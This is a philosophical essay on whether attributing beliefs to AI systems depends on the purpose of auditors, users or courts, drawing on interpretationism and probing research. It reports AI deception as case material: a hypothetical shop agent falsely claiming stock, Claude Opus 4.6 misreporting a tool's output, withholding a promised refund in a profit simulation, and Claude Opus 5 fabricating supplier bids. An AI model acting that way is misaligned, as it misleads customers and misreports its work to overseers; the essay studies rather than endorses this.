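# Whether the standard for attributing beliefs to an AI system depends on who is asking: safety auditors, users and courts

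## Who attributes beliefs to an AI system, and for what

People describe AI systems in the words they use for one another. They say that a chatbot "thinks" a museum closes at six, that a coding assistant "knew" its test had failed, or that a model "lied". Each of these is an attribution, a claim that a system has a mental state such as a belief. Philosophers have long argued about which things have mental states. A narrower question is whether everyone who acts on attributions to AI systems should judge them by the same standard. The answer is not obvious, because safety auditors, ordinary users and courts make or reject attributions for different reasons.

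In a hypothetical case, a shop owner puts an AI agent in charge of answering customers and instructs it to raise sales. The agent is a program that runs on a language model and can act through software tools. A customer asks whether a certain kettle is in stock. The agent checks the inventory tool, which returns a stock of zero. It then tells the customer that the kettle is in stock, and she orders it.

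A safety auditor who reads the log will ask whether the agent represented the stock as zero and misled the customer on purpose. The auditor mainly wants to know whether a system that misstates stock to make a sale would misstate other things for other ends when nobody is checking. The customer wants to know whether she can rely on what the agent tells her, and she has no kettle whether it lied or made a mistake. If she sues, a court asks whether the statement binds the shop and who knew that it was false. Courts can often settle the first question under contract and agency law without attributing mental states to the software. In criminal and tort cases, they tend to look for knowledge or intent in a person or a company.

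Companies already run agents much like this one. Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs connected one of Anthropic's Claude models to a small vending machine in Anthropic's office. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the prompt in *Project Vend*. It cast the model as the machine's owner, with the task of generating profits. For a second phase, Anthropic added a customer-record system and better inventory management.

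### How the agent comes to write the sentence

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes the steps. The model first converts each token into a long list of numbers that carries information about that token alone. Then, layer after layer, a mechanism called attention updates each list with information from the tokens before it, so the list for "sat" in "the cat sat" comes to carry information about the cat. The model computes its probabilities from the last token's final list. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In training, the model first learns to predict a vast amount of existing text, and developers then adjust it towards responses that human or AI raters prefer.

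An agent runs this process in a loop. When the model's output is formatted as a tool request, the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. So when the shop's agent answers the customer, its input contains the owner's instruction to sell, the customer's question and a line giving the stock as zero. The model processes all of this as tokens. Training makes the next sentence likely to agree with the inventory line but doesn't guarantee it, and the instruction to sell may make agreement less likely.

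A case similar to the kettle case occurred in tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In the model's system card, a report on its capabilities and safety, Anthropic describes a maths problem for which a tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Early analysis found active features (internal patterns that researchers have matched to concepts) for bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model had meant to deceive. They traced the computations behind the answer and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, before the tool ran, and had reported that result in place of the tool's. But features for deception also became active just after the false report, and a version of the model that researchers had trained to describe such internal states in words produced "The assistant is about to complete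 a deceptive response." Anthropic concluded that the false report came from the earlier computation and that the model then recognised it as misleading. The record therefore gives some support both to calling this an honest mistake and to calling it deception.

The same system card describes a case with a much plainer motive. In Vending-Bench 2, a business simulation that Andon Labs runs, the prompt made the model's bank balance after a year the sole measure of its performance. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund of $3.50 and did not send it. In its written reasoning afterwards, it considered claiming that the payment had gone through, rejected that as dishonest, decided to pay, and then reconsidered because "every dollar matters". Anthropic counts this as lying to customers. That may be right, but because the reasoning came after the promise, it is better evidence that the model was willing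 to break a promise than that the promise was insincere from the start. The pattern continued with a later model. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, in a later run where it reached a record average balance of $11,182.

### Belief, desire, knowledge and intent

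*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. A belief need not involve pondering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of believing that a coffee mug is on the desk. Belief also does not obviously require consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether AI systems can have lives that go well or badly, argues that most theories of belief do not require conscious experience. Whether the agent believed that the stock was zero is therefore a separate question from whether it felt anything.

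Desire is wanting something to be the case. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) notes that people who find "belief" and "desire" too loaded for machines often speak of a system's models and goals instead. The distinction matters whichever words are used, because it affects what an agent does. An agent that models a shop's shelf as empty will try to reorder stock, but one whose goal is an empty shelf will hold a clearance sale.

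To know something, a person must believe it, it must be true, and the person must be right by more than luck. If the agent believed the inventory tool, and the tool was accurate, then on the ordinary understanding it knew that the kettle was out of stock. If it believed that the kettle was on the shelf, it was wrong and so did not know it. Intent is a commitment to doing something or bringing something about. The agent might have intended to write the sentence without intending the customer to end up with a false belief, and it would have misled her on purpose only if it intended the false belief.

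Beliefs and desires are hard to attribute one at a time. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of both. Roughly, to desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief, along with one's others, were true. Each definition refers to the other state, so the message about the kettle fits an agent that believes the shelf is empty and wants a sale just as well as one that believes the shelf is full and wants to be helpful.

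### Interpretationism and its rival

Interpretationism, whose best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is the view that a system believes something if and only if the best interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, formulate it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions just in case the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. Very roughly, a hypothesis explains behaviour well if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and makes sufficiently accurate predictions across a sufficiently wide range of circumstances, including ones that never come about. The hypothesis that a falling apple wants to reach the ground is no simpler than gravity and predicts worse, so the apple has no such desire. A person who buys a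 coffee does have a desire for it, because describing her cells instead would be enormously more complex and the gain in accuracy would not make up for that. Interpretationists require no further fact about a system's inner workings or experience.

The best interpretation is the assignment of beliefs and desires that scores highest by a stated standard, such as prediction or intelligibility. The idea grew out of a 1970s thought experiment, recounted by Chalmers, in which David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind, and asked how one could get from those facts to what Karl believes, wants and means. Davidson's version gives the interpreter only Karl's behaviour. One interpretation of the shop's agent is that it believes the shelf is empty and wants the sale anyway. Another is that it believes the shelf is full and wants to answer correctly.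 If the standard is prediction, we can choose between them by varying the situation. Suppose the warehouse manager asks about the kettle. A deceptive agent should give her the true figure, since lying to her wouldn't make a sale, while a mistaken agent should tell her that the kettle is there. If trivial changes of wording change the answer, neither interpretation predicts much, and the agent may have no settled belief about the kettle.

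The principle of charity limits which interpretations are acceptable. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) quotes Davidson's summary that we make most sense of other people when we interpret them "in a way that optimizes agreement", that is, as believing mostly what we take to be true. Interpretationists usually add that the system's beliefs and desires should make its actions reasonable. Without some such rule, an interpreter could explain any behaviour by pairing a bizarre belief with a bizarre desire. Charity does not settle the kettle case, because it supports two interpretations. A reasonable agent given a reading of zero would believe it, which suggests that the agent's message was insincere. Interpreting the message itself charitably suggests that the agent meant what it wrote and had made a mistake.

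Representationalism, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, holds that a system believes a proposition only if it has an internal state that represents that proposition and plays the right causal role in what the system does. A representationalist would look inside the agent for a state that stands for zero stock and ask what that state did. Researchers have had some success in finding states that represent things. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate classifier, given only the model's internal activity, could tell whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. It is harder to show that such a state guides behaviour in the way a belief does.

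The two views can lead to different conclusions about whether language models have beliefs at all. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents have beliefs and desires on every viable interpretationist theory. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hesitant. They think the question may be easier for the representationalist, because researchers can inspect a model's internals completely, whereas small changes to the prompt can change its behaviour. One reply they consider is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the underlying beliefs and goals are stable but the model does not always say what it believes, so the inconsistency would be evidence of lying. An auditor and a customer could interpret the same inconsistent behaviour differently.

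### The central argument

If interpretationism is right, the choice of standard partly determines whether the agent believed that the shelf was empty. The standard could then be interest-relative, meaning that it varies with the purpose of whoever attributes the belief.

1. What a system believes is what the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it.
2. Which interpretation counts as best depends on what the interpretation is for.
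3. Auditors, users and courts interpret AI systems for different ends.
4. So the standards by which they correctly attribute beliefs to the same system may differ.

The first premise is interpretationism. A representationalist will reject it, because if a belief is a particular internal state, whether the agent has it doesn't depend on who is asking.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, to which philosophers have serious objections. The premise is tempting because the word "sufficiently" in Lederman and Mahowald's account leaves open how much accuracy is enough, and over how wide a range of circumstances, and the purpose of the attribution seems a natural way to decide. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a paper on testing tools for detecting AI deception, openly adopts a pragmatic standard: a system has a belief to the extent that modelling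 it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. That standard suits an auditor, but it does not follow that an attribution is true because an auditor finds it useful. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Lederman and Mahowald quote, made this distinction in 1979. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

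The third premise is the least controversial. Chalmers makes a related distinction between explaining an AI system to the people its decisions affect, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis, and explaining it to researchers, who want to know how it works. He does not suggest that the system's beliefs change with the audience. The conclusion is only that the standards "may" differ, because people with different purposes can still need the same thing from an interpretation. For example, an auditor and a customer might both want to know, above all, what the agent will say the next time its inventory tool returns zero.

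## Whether what a system believes can depend on the interpreter's purpose

Most interpretationists would reject the second premise of the central argument, that the best interpretation depends on what the interpretation is for. They accept that people interpret one another for many reasons, but they think a single standard decides whether an attribution is true, whether an auditor or a customer makes it. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, sets out three versions of this view, from Davidson, Dennett and the philosopher Bruno Mölder, and argues that interpretationists should abandon it.

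### Intelligibility, prediction and common practice

Davidson held that the best interpretation is the one that makes the believer most intelligible as a rational agent. He expected one standard for everyone because of a process he called triangulation, in which two interpreters talk to each other and compare their beliefs with the objects those beliefs are about. They can do this only if they take themselves to share a world, and what a third party believes is one more fact about that world. So if an auditor and a customer disagree about whether a shop's AI agent believed that the shelf was empty, Davidson would conclude that at least one of them lacks evidence or is reasoning badly. He allowed that interpreters may describe the same belief differently, but he thought this no more troubling than giving the same temperature as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius.

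In Dennett's terms, we take the intentional stance when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He holds that the best interpretation is the one that usefully predicts the most behaviour. Curry reads him as arguing that natural selection gave people this way of thinking because it let them predict one another, so every attribution ought to aim at prediction. That inference seems shaky, because people often put evolved capacities to new uses, and it isn't obvious why the original use should decide which attributions are true.

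In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues, against Davidson, that rival interpretations can tie. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each interpret a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do. Their interpretations mostly agree, but they sometimes bet differently, and each dismisses the lost bets as noise. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Dennett thinks this might not show that Brown had the better interpretation, because Jones may have won other bets, such as whether she would order the steak or the lobster. If both do well in the long run and neither can find a pattern in the other's successes, no further fact settles which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs, and the observer chooses between them on pragmatic grounds.

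Dennett does not think every interpretation survives in this way. Someone who can save an interpretation only by claiming that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates should abandon it. Curry also points out that Dennett elsewhere calls radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible", so Dennett expects one interpretation to be best for almost all purposes.

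In Mölder's theory, someone has a belief if it is "canonically ascribable" to them. Roughly, this means that competent members of the community could ascribe it on the available evidence and would have no good reason to take it back. The fuller definition, which Jackman quotes in *Interpretivism and “Canonical” Ascriptions*, requires the ascription to come close to the greatest possible coherence with the subject's other mental states, behaviour, environment and personal background. Mölder wanted a standard stricter than accepting any interpreter's verdict, which would make it impossible to be mistaken about what others believe, but looser than accepting only an all-knowing interpreter's verdict. Jackman objected that an ordinary verdict can agree with an ideal one, and Mölder (2018) replies in *Mind Re-ascribed* that ordinary people would meet the ideal standard only by luck.

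The community supplies a common standard because its members share a folk psychology, the everyday scheme for explaining actions by beliefs and desires. But Mölder's position leaves more room for variation than Curry suggests. Curry reads him as treating any clash between two ascriptions as a reason to revise one of them. Jackman quotes Mölder as allowing that a subject has all the variant states that are canonically ascribable. Mölder also says that correctness is relative to a folk psychology. If a community explained its members' actions by states of the soul, ascriptions of those states could be correct by its scheme and incorrect by ours. He avoids total relativism by preferring whichever scheme allows more canonical ascriptions. For AI systems, which ascriptions are correct would depend heavily on which community is relevant. If safety researchers have developed their own folk psychology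 for language models, their verdicts and the public's might both meet Mölder's standard.

### The priest and the deacon

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) listed both religious believers and computers as hard cases for belief attribution. Curry's main example is a parishioner in a small Catholic church who is having doubts. The priest and the deacon discuss how to counsel her. She asks a lot of questions and has said that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", but she attends mass every Sunday, recites the creed and never misses a Bible study. Curry stipulates that the two men agree about all her dispositions, that is, about how she tends to think, feel, act and react. But the deacon takes her at her word and says that she does not believe in the resurrection. The priest, who regards thoughtful participation in the life of the church as the surest sign of belief, says that she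 does. Their advice differs because the deacon wants to bring her to believe, while the priest wants to strengthen a belief he thinks she already has.

Further observation of the parishioner could not settle this, because the priest and the deacon disagree only about which dispositions add up to the belief. Curry borrows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's idea that to believe something is to match a stereotype, a pattern of acting, thinking and feeling that an attributor identifies with taking it to be true. Curry calls this pattern a model of belief. The parishioner matches the priest's model, in which practice counts most, but not the deacon's, in which the creed counts most. Curry concludes that both men can be right, because she believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model but not relative to the deacon's.

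Curry refuses to call one model correct because people attribute beliefs for many different ends. They do it to make sense of one another, as Davidson says, and to predict and explain, but also to judge people, control their behavior and manage how others see them. Someone trying to understand a loved one will use a slow and detailed model, while someone who wants to humble a stranger will use a crude one. Curry also cites evidence from psychology that culture affects how people learn to attribute beliefs, and that people model members of their own group in more detail than outsiders. He adds the philosopher Shannon Spaulding's argument that intelligent, well-meaning people with the same evidence often disagree deeply about what someone believes.

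This evidence shows that people use different models to attribute beliefs. It doesn't show that all these models are correct, and some of the variation looks a lot like error. Prejudice, for example, can fairly be described as using a cruder model for outsiders. Curry answers that a model can be worse for an attributor's purposes without making the attributions false, because nothing in the nature of belief singles out one model as the right one. Defenders of a single standard deny this premise, so the psychological evidence can't settle the question alone.

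The parishioner case can also be explained without making belief relative to the interpreter's purpose. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) describes in-between cases, where a careful speaker should neither simply attribute a belief nor simply deny it. If the parishioner is one of these, the priest and the deacon have both oversimplified, and everybody should give the same verdict. Curry himself grants that the two men might agree that she has a sceptical but reverent attitude if they modelled her in particular. They would then disagree only about whether to call that attitude belief, so their disagreement would seem less like one about her mind.

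Curry gives two versions of his conclusion, and only the second makes belief depend directly on purpose. In the version he prefers, belief is relative to the model that an attributor actually uses. Purposes help to shape models, but an auditor and a customer who use the same model should reach the same verdict, however much their aims differ. He offers the second version to interpretationists who insist that norms are built into belief. In that version, the purpose itself sets the standard, so an attribution made to predict behaviour is judged by how well it predicts, and one made to regulate behaviour is judged by something else. The second premise of the central argument depends on this version, which Curry finds implausible.

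### The case against the interpreter's interests

*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* (Ball, 2022) begins with a problem that makes an appeal to interests tempting. An interpretation has to specify what a system's beliefs are about, and physics helps little with this. Tea is much closer to pure H2O than seawater is, yet people call seawater, but not tea, water. Noam Chomsky concluded that whether something is water depends on human interests. Perhaps, then, people can interpret one another because they share interests, and an account of correct interpretation should mention those interests.

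Ball's main objection uses Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him. Lions care about different things from us, and where the interests of the lion and the interpreter differ, a correct interpretation should surely follow the lion's. The same applies when the agent says a kettle is "in stock". Suppose the customer cares only whether the kettle can reach her by tomorrow, while the agent's inventory tool counts boxes in a warehouse. If she interprets the agent according to her own concern, she will attribute to it a belief about delivery that it doesn't have.

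Ball does leave the interpreter one kind of interest, using an argument from John Hawthorne. Anyone interested in whether the kettle is in stock is thereby interested in whether it is true that the kettle is in stock. Every agent therefore has an interest in the truth, whatever else it wants, and this makes it appropriate to interpret systems as having beliefs that can be true or false. Ball calls this "the pure form of interestedness". Since all interpreters have it, it gives no reason to expect a system's beliefs to vary between interpreters. Ball is trying to find the best version of interpretationism, but he doesn't commit himself to it.

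He also discusses a worry about circularity in Curry's view, which he quotes from Robert Williams. If what the agent believes depends on the auditor's projects and beliefs, then those must depend on someone else's projects and beliefs, and so on without end. Ball himself accepts a milder circularity. Interpreters pick out certain patterns of behaviour, and interpreting is itself one of those patterns, so we can't explain belief without mentioning interpretation, though nothing exists beyond the patterns and dispositions. A defender of Curry could presumably say the same, and the case against Curry would then rest mainly on the lion example.

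The lion argument concerns what a belief is about. The priest and the deacon agree on that and on what matters to the parishioner. They disagree about which dispositions amount to believing a proposition they both understand, and it is hard to see how following the parishioner's interests rather than their own would settle the disagreement.

### The kettle, with all the evidence in

The original kettle case is a poor test of these positions because the auditor has read the log and the customer hasn't, so their disagreement may come from their different evidence. Suppose instead that both know exactly how the agent would behave in any situation. Whenever its tool returns a stock of zero, it orders more kettles from the supplier, but it tells everyone who asks, even the warehouse manager, that the kettle is in stock. The auditor, who worries about what the agent will do with its tools, gives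 most weight to its orders and says it believes the shelf is empty. The customer, who deals only with its messages, gives most weight to those and says it believes the kettle is there.

On Curry's view, both could be right. Whether the agent lied to the customer then also seems relative to a model, because an ordinary lie involves saying what one doesn't believe. Schwitzgebel's in-between verdict would avoid this result. Prediction can't help here, because the two already agree about everything the agent would do. Charity doesn't clearly favour either interpretation, because an agent that believes the shelf is empty has no good reason to mislead the manager, and one that believes the kettle is there has no good reason to order more.

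Ball would reply that the customer's dependence on the messages is a fact about her and not about the agent. He would also want both interpreters to use every kind of evidence, since in his view no fact is off limits. We would credit creatures that see as bees do with beliefs about ultraviolet colours, even though we need a theory of optics to detect those colours. By the same reasoning, a language model's internal activity is evidence about its beliefs even if no customer could inspect it. Mölder is more restrictive. He accepts that science can enrich folk psychology, but not that it can overrule the ordinary criteria with factors that play no part in ordinary practice. If an auditor relied solely on an internal state, with no link to anything people recognise as believing, to claim that the agent believed the shelf was empty, Mölder would call that a change of topic.

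Neither Ball's argument nor the extra evidence he allows is certain to settle what this agent believes. He gives a reason to ignore what the customer happens to care about, but two interpretations may still remain. He is probably right, though, that the difference in purpose does not explain much. The customer wants a kettle, and she can tell from the agent's orders to the supplier whether one is coming, so she has her own good reason to give those orders weight. If she does, she may arrive at the auditor's model without changing her purpose.

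### Whether anything then goes

Curry argues that people can be wrong about what a system believes even if belief is relative to an attributor's model, because an attribution is true only if the system has the dispositions that the model requires. Suppose the customer's model requires the agent to say that the kettle is in stock whoever asks, but the agent truthfully tells the manager that it isn't. Her claim that the agent believes the kettle is in stock is then false by her own model.

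There are also limits on what can serve as a model of belief. Curry considers a priest who counts someone as believing in the resurrection if they support the Alabama Crimson Tide, a football team, and don't laugh when the priest's toupee slips. This doesn't model taking the world to be a certain way. Curry says such models would be useless to the people who held them, but he does not exclude them by a rule built into the concept of belief. He adds that teaching, praise and teasing keep most people's models alike. Conflicts like the one between the priest and the deacon should therefore be unusual in ordinary life.

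The harder problem is that attributors can change their models. Curry says that if the deacon adopts the priest's model, he is now right that the parishioner believes and was right before that she did not, although nothing about her has changed. Similarly, a company whose agent misstates its stock could in principle adopt a very demanding model on which software never believes anything. Its claim that the agent never lied would then be true relative to that model. Curry could say that the model serves almost everyone else badly, but not that this makes the claim false, so critics would have to attack the choice of model. That may work well enough among people who have spent their lives adjusting to one another's models. It looks less reliable for AI systems, which are new and whose makers have money at stake.

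### Attitudes of belief and cognitive states

Curry limits his relativism to one of two things that people call belief. Attitudes of belief, which we attribute to one another in everyday life, are relative to models. Cognitive states of belief are parts of a cognitive system, and some scientists posit them to explain how the system represents its surroundings and produces behaviour. Whether the parishioner has a cognitive state of belief in the resurrection has one answer for everybody, though Curry takes no position on whether such states exist. In *How beliefs are like colors*, Curry defends the distinction by comparing attitudes of belief to perceived colours, which don't line up neatly with objects' physical properties. A raspberry might look dull to a person and vivid to a bear. The bear will find raspberries more easily, but neither is mistaken about the colour that the raspberry has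 for it.

Anthropic's researchers were studying something closer to a cognitive state when they traced how Claude Opus 4.6 had arrived at 491 before its tool ran. Likewise, the question of whether the shop's agent has an internal state that stands for zero stock and causes it to order kettles has the same answer whoever asks. An interpretationist about attitudes and a representationalist about cognitive states could then both be right. The auditor and the customer might also be asking about different things rather than applying two standards to the same belief.

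The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko has argued that it is better to identify beliefs with dispositions and leave interpreters out. Curry (2023) replies in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* that we would then have no principled way to say which dispositions make up which belief, unless we fell back on internal states or some similar theory. For example, the agent that orders kettles and denies needing them has the same dispositions whatever anyone thinks of them, but those dispositions don't settle whether its orders or its messages should count for more.

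### Four things that "the standard depends on the purpose" can mean

People who say that the standard for attributing a belief depends on the purpose could mean any of four things about the kettle case.

1. What the agent believes varies. It believes that the shelf is empty relative to the auditor, and does not believe it relative to the customer.
2. What the sentence says varies. "The agent believes that the shelf is empty" makes one claim when the auditor says it and another when the customer does, as contextualists hold about sentences with "knows".
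3. The evidence required varies. The agent's belief is the same for everyone, but an auditor deciding whether to shut it down may need a different amount of evidence from a customer deciding whether to complain.
4. The concept varies. "Belief" is one word for several concepts, and the auditor and the customer are using different ones.

Curry argues that what a system believes varies. On his preferred version of this view, it varies with the attributor's model and only indirectly with the attributor's purpose. He also distinguishes attitudes from cognitive states, which commits him to more than one concept of belief. The two claims are independent, since someone could accept the distinction and still think that a system's attitudes are the same whoever attributes them.

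Curry does not present his relativism as a thesis about what sentences mean, but the parable fits such a thesis about equally well. Perhaps the priest uses "believes" to mean something like living the faith, and the deacon uses it to mean assenting to the creed. Both would then speak truly, without anything about the parishioner's mind being relative to them. Curry stresses that the two models track different patterns of dispositions rather than just measuring one pattern on two scales, but a contextualist would expect that too. The difference between the two accounts may be small in practice, because on either one the priest and the deacon could end their argument by explaining what they each count as believing.

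Davidson accepts only a trivial version of the claim about sentences. "It is 32 degrees" means different things in Fahrenheit and Celsius, and he thinks the choice between interpretations is never more substantial than the choice between those scales. Dennett allows what someone believes to depend on the observer when two interpretations are equally good. He also says that our choice between a simple pattern with many errors and a complicated one with few may depend on "how dangerous errors are". This is close to the claim about evidence, but it concerns which pattern to use rather than how much evidence we need that the pattern is there.

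Mölder holds that words such as "believes" have a common meaning, which ascribing a belief does not change. He therefore rejects the claim that the sentence varies in meaning within one community, and he makes what a subject believes relative to the community's folk psychology, not to the purposes of individual interpreters. He doubts that communities with very different schemes mean the same thing by "belief", which brings him close to the claim about concepts. *Awareness of Belief* makes a related proposal that Davidson and Dennett are describing two kinds of awareness of belief, mindreading and interpreting, rather than giving conflicting accounts of one. If so, intelligibility and prediction may not compete.

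Ball argues against letting beliefs vary with the interests of particular interpreters. His argument does not affect the claim about evidence, because how sure an auditor should be before acting on a belief attribution is a separate question from what makes the attribution true. None of these philosophers makes the claim about evidence a central thesis, but all of them could accept it, and so could a representationalist who rejects the first premise of the central argument.

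## What each purpose demands of a belief attribution to a language model

How much evidence an auditor or a customer should want depends partly on what counts as evidence that a language model believes something. Some researchers look for beliefs among the model's internal states, while others ask only whether attributing a belief helps predict what the model does.

### Looking inside the model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief. They look for a way that the model marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks when producing text. They study internal states because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly for language models. If someone can win a dollar by betting on either of two outcomes, her choice shows which she thinks is more likely, but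 a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and edit every number in a model's computations.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model trained only to predict the next word might still form beliefs as a means of doing so. In their view, sceptics who think the search for beliefs is hopeless confuse the goal of training with the means by which the model reaches it. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and people still ended up with many true beliefs.

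The main tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. To build a probe for truth, they run the model on many sentences they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". They then train the probe on the activations from one layer and the correct labels, without showing it the sentences. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth. That may not be a belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for counting it as one, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

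### Accuracy and coherence

A representation is accurate if what researchers decode from it is mostly true on questions the model should get right. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. The classifier, or probe, that recovered the Othello board from a model's activity found a representation that meets this condition. Azaria and Mitchell's probes for truth seemed to find one too, but their test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing.

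*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of the same facts, they scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes scored well on negated statements.

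Work by Bürger and colleagues suggests an explanation. According to *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026), they found two directions in a model's activations that track truth, one general and one sensitive to whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. In a simplified version, let *t* be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction tracks *t* and the other tracks *t* × *p*. The two are equal on affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those sentences could learn either one. If it learns *t* × *p*, it will get every negated sentence wrong.

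*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether the probes are to blame, and hypothesises that success on negations depends more on the model. Friedman and Duede also think later work may have overcome many of these problems. But failures on negation were easy to find, and others may be harder. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe. A probe meant to detect whether the shop has an item in stock might likewise have learned to detect whether the website lists it, and the probe would look accurate until a listed item sold out.

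Coherence requires a representation to stay consistent when the wording changes, and to work for combinations of sentences as well as single ones. For example, it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. Chalmers discusses an edited fact that is less consistent. Researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But edits of this kind seem to work in only one direction, and the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce the Eiffel Tower.

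Researchers can test a model's coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Coherence isn't enough to establish belief, though, since the plot of a well-made novel is also coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in current models' representations, and recommends measuring how far they depart from it rather than asking whether they have it.

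A related question is whether models change their probabilities sensibly when they get new evidence. Bayes' theorem says how they should. Suppose the shop's agent starts out 90% confident that the kettle is in stock. Its inventory tool wrongly reports zero for 1% of items that are in stock, and correctly reports zero for 99% of items that aren't. After a reading of zero, the agent's confidence should be

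(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08.

Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how closely models from five families follow this rule, and found that larger and more capable models follow it more closely. They tested only models that had not yet been trained into chatbots, so their results are weaker evidence about the systems that customers use. Herrmann and Levinstein leave such changes over time out of their conditions for belief because they think it is unclear what kind of consistency over time belief requires.

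### Uniformity and use

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If a probe can read a model's beliefs about cities, it should also be able to read its beliefs about numbers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on several types of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical truth, and found that they carried over well between most of them. But they failed on two kinds of lying, one of them sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together did well, so the models do have some general representation of truth. An auditor could still miss it by training a probe on too narrow a set of examples.

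Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is a pragmatic condition. A model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that nobody could decode systematically, but they would see little use in saying that it had a representation of truth. Their standard therefore already depends partly on what interpreters can do with a representation, although they have in mind a purpose that researchers share.

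The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Researchers test this by editing the activations. In the Othello model, they replaced the pattern for a black tile on a square with the pattern for a white one, and the model chose moves that suited the altered board. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, swapped the activations that seemed to mark truth and falsehood, and checked whether its answers got worse.

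A probe can track the truth without meeting this condition. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine an Othello model whose activations record only the list of moves. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from the moves. Its readings would be accurate even though the model didn't represent the board. The editing experiments are good evidence against this for the real Othello model, although other research suggests that the model also relies on a collection of rules of thumb.

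The problem is worse in the kettle case because the inventory reading is in the text the agent processes. The agent's activations almost certainly encode the zero somewhere, so a probe could find it whether the agent was misleading the customer or had taken "in stock" from the product page and ignored the tool. Likewise, when Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 instead of its tool's 492, finding 492 in its activations would not have shown that the model was acting on it.

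Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest system and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs. So even after a successful edit, the auditor must know what the agent is trying to achieve in order to predict which sentence it will write.

### What behaviour can show

Lederman and Mahowald argue from behaviour alone. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, which is plainly Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used that name for him before, which counts against the rival theory that language models are like libraries and only pass on meanings people have already put into texts. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer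 to Robespierre, and this also predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight.

A defender of the library theory could say that the name gets its meaning from the user's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald answer that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to generate the prompt. They give more weight to the suggestion that readers supply the meaning, but doubt that it can distinguish the model's text from the same words blown into sand by the wind. They also say that showing how reliably models use names this way would take much more work. The argument will persuade only people who give interpretationism some credence.

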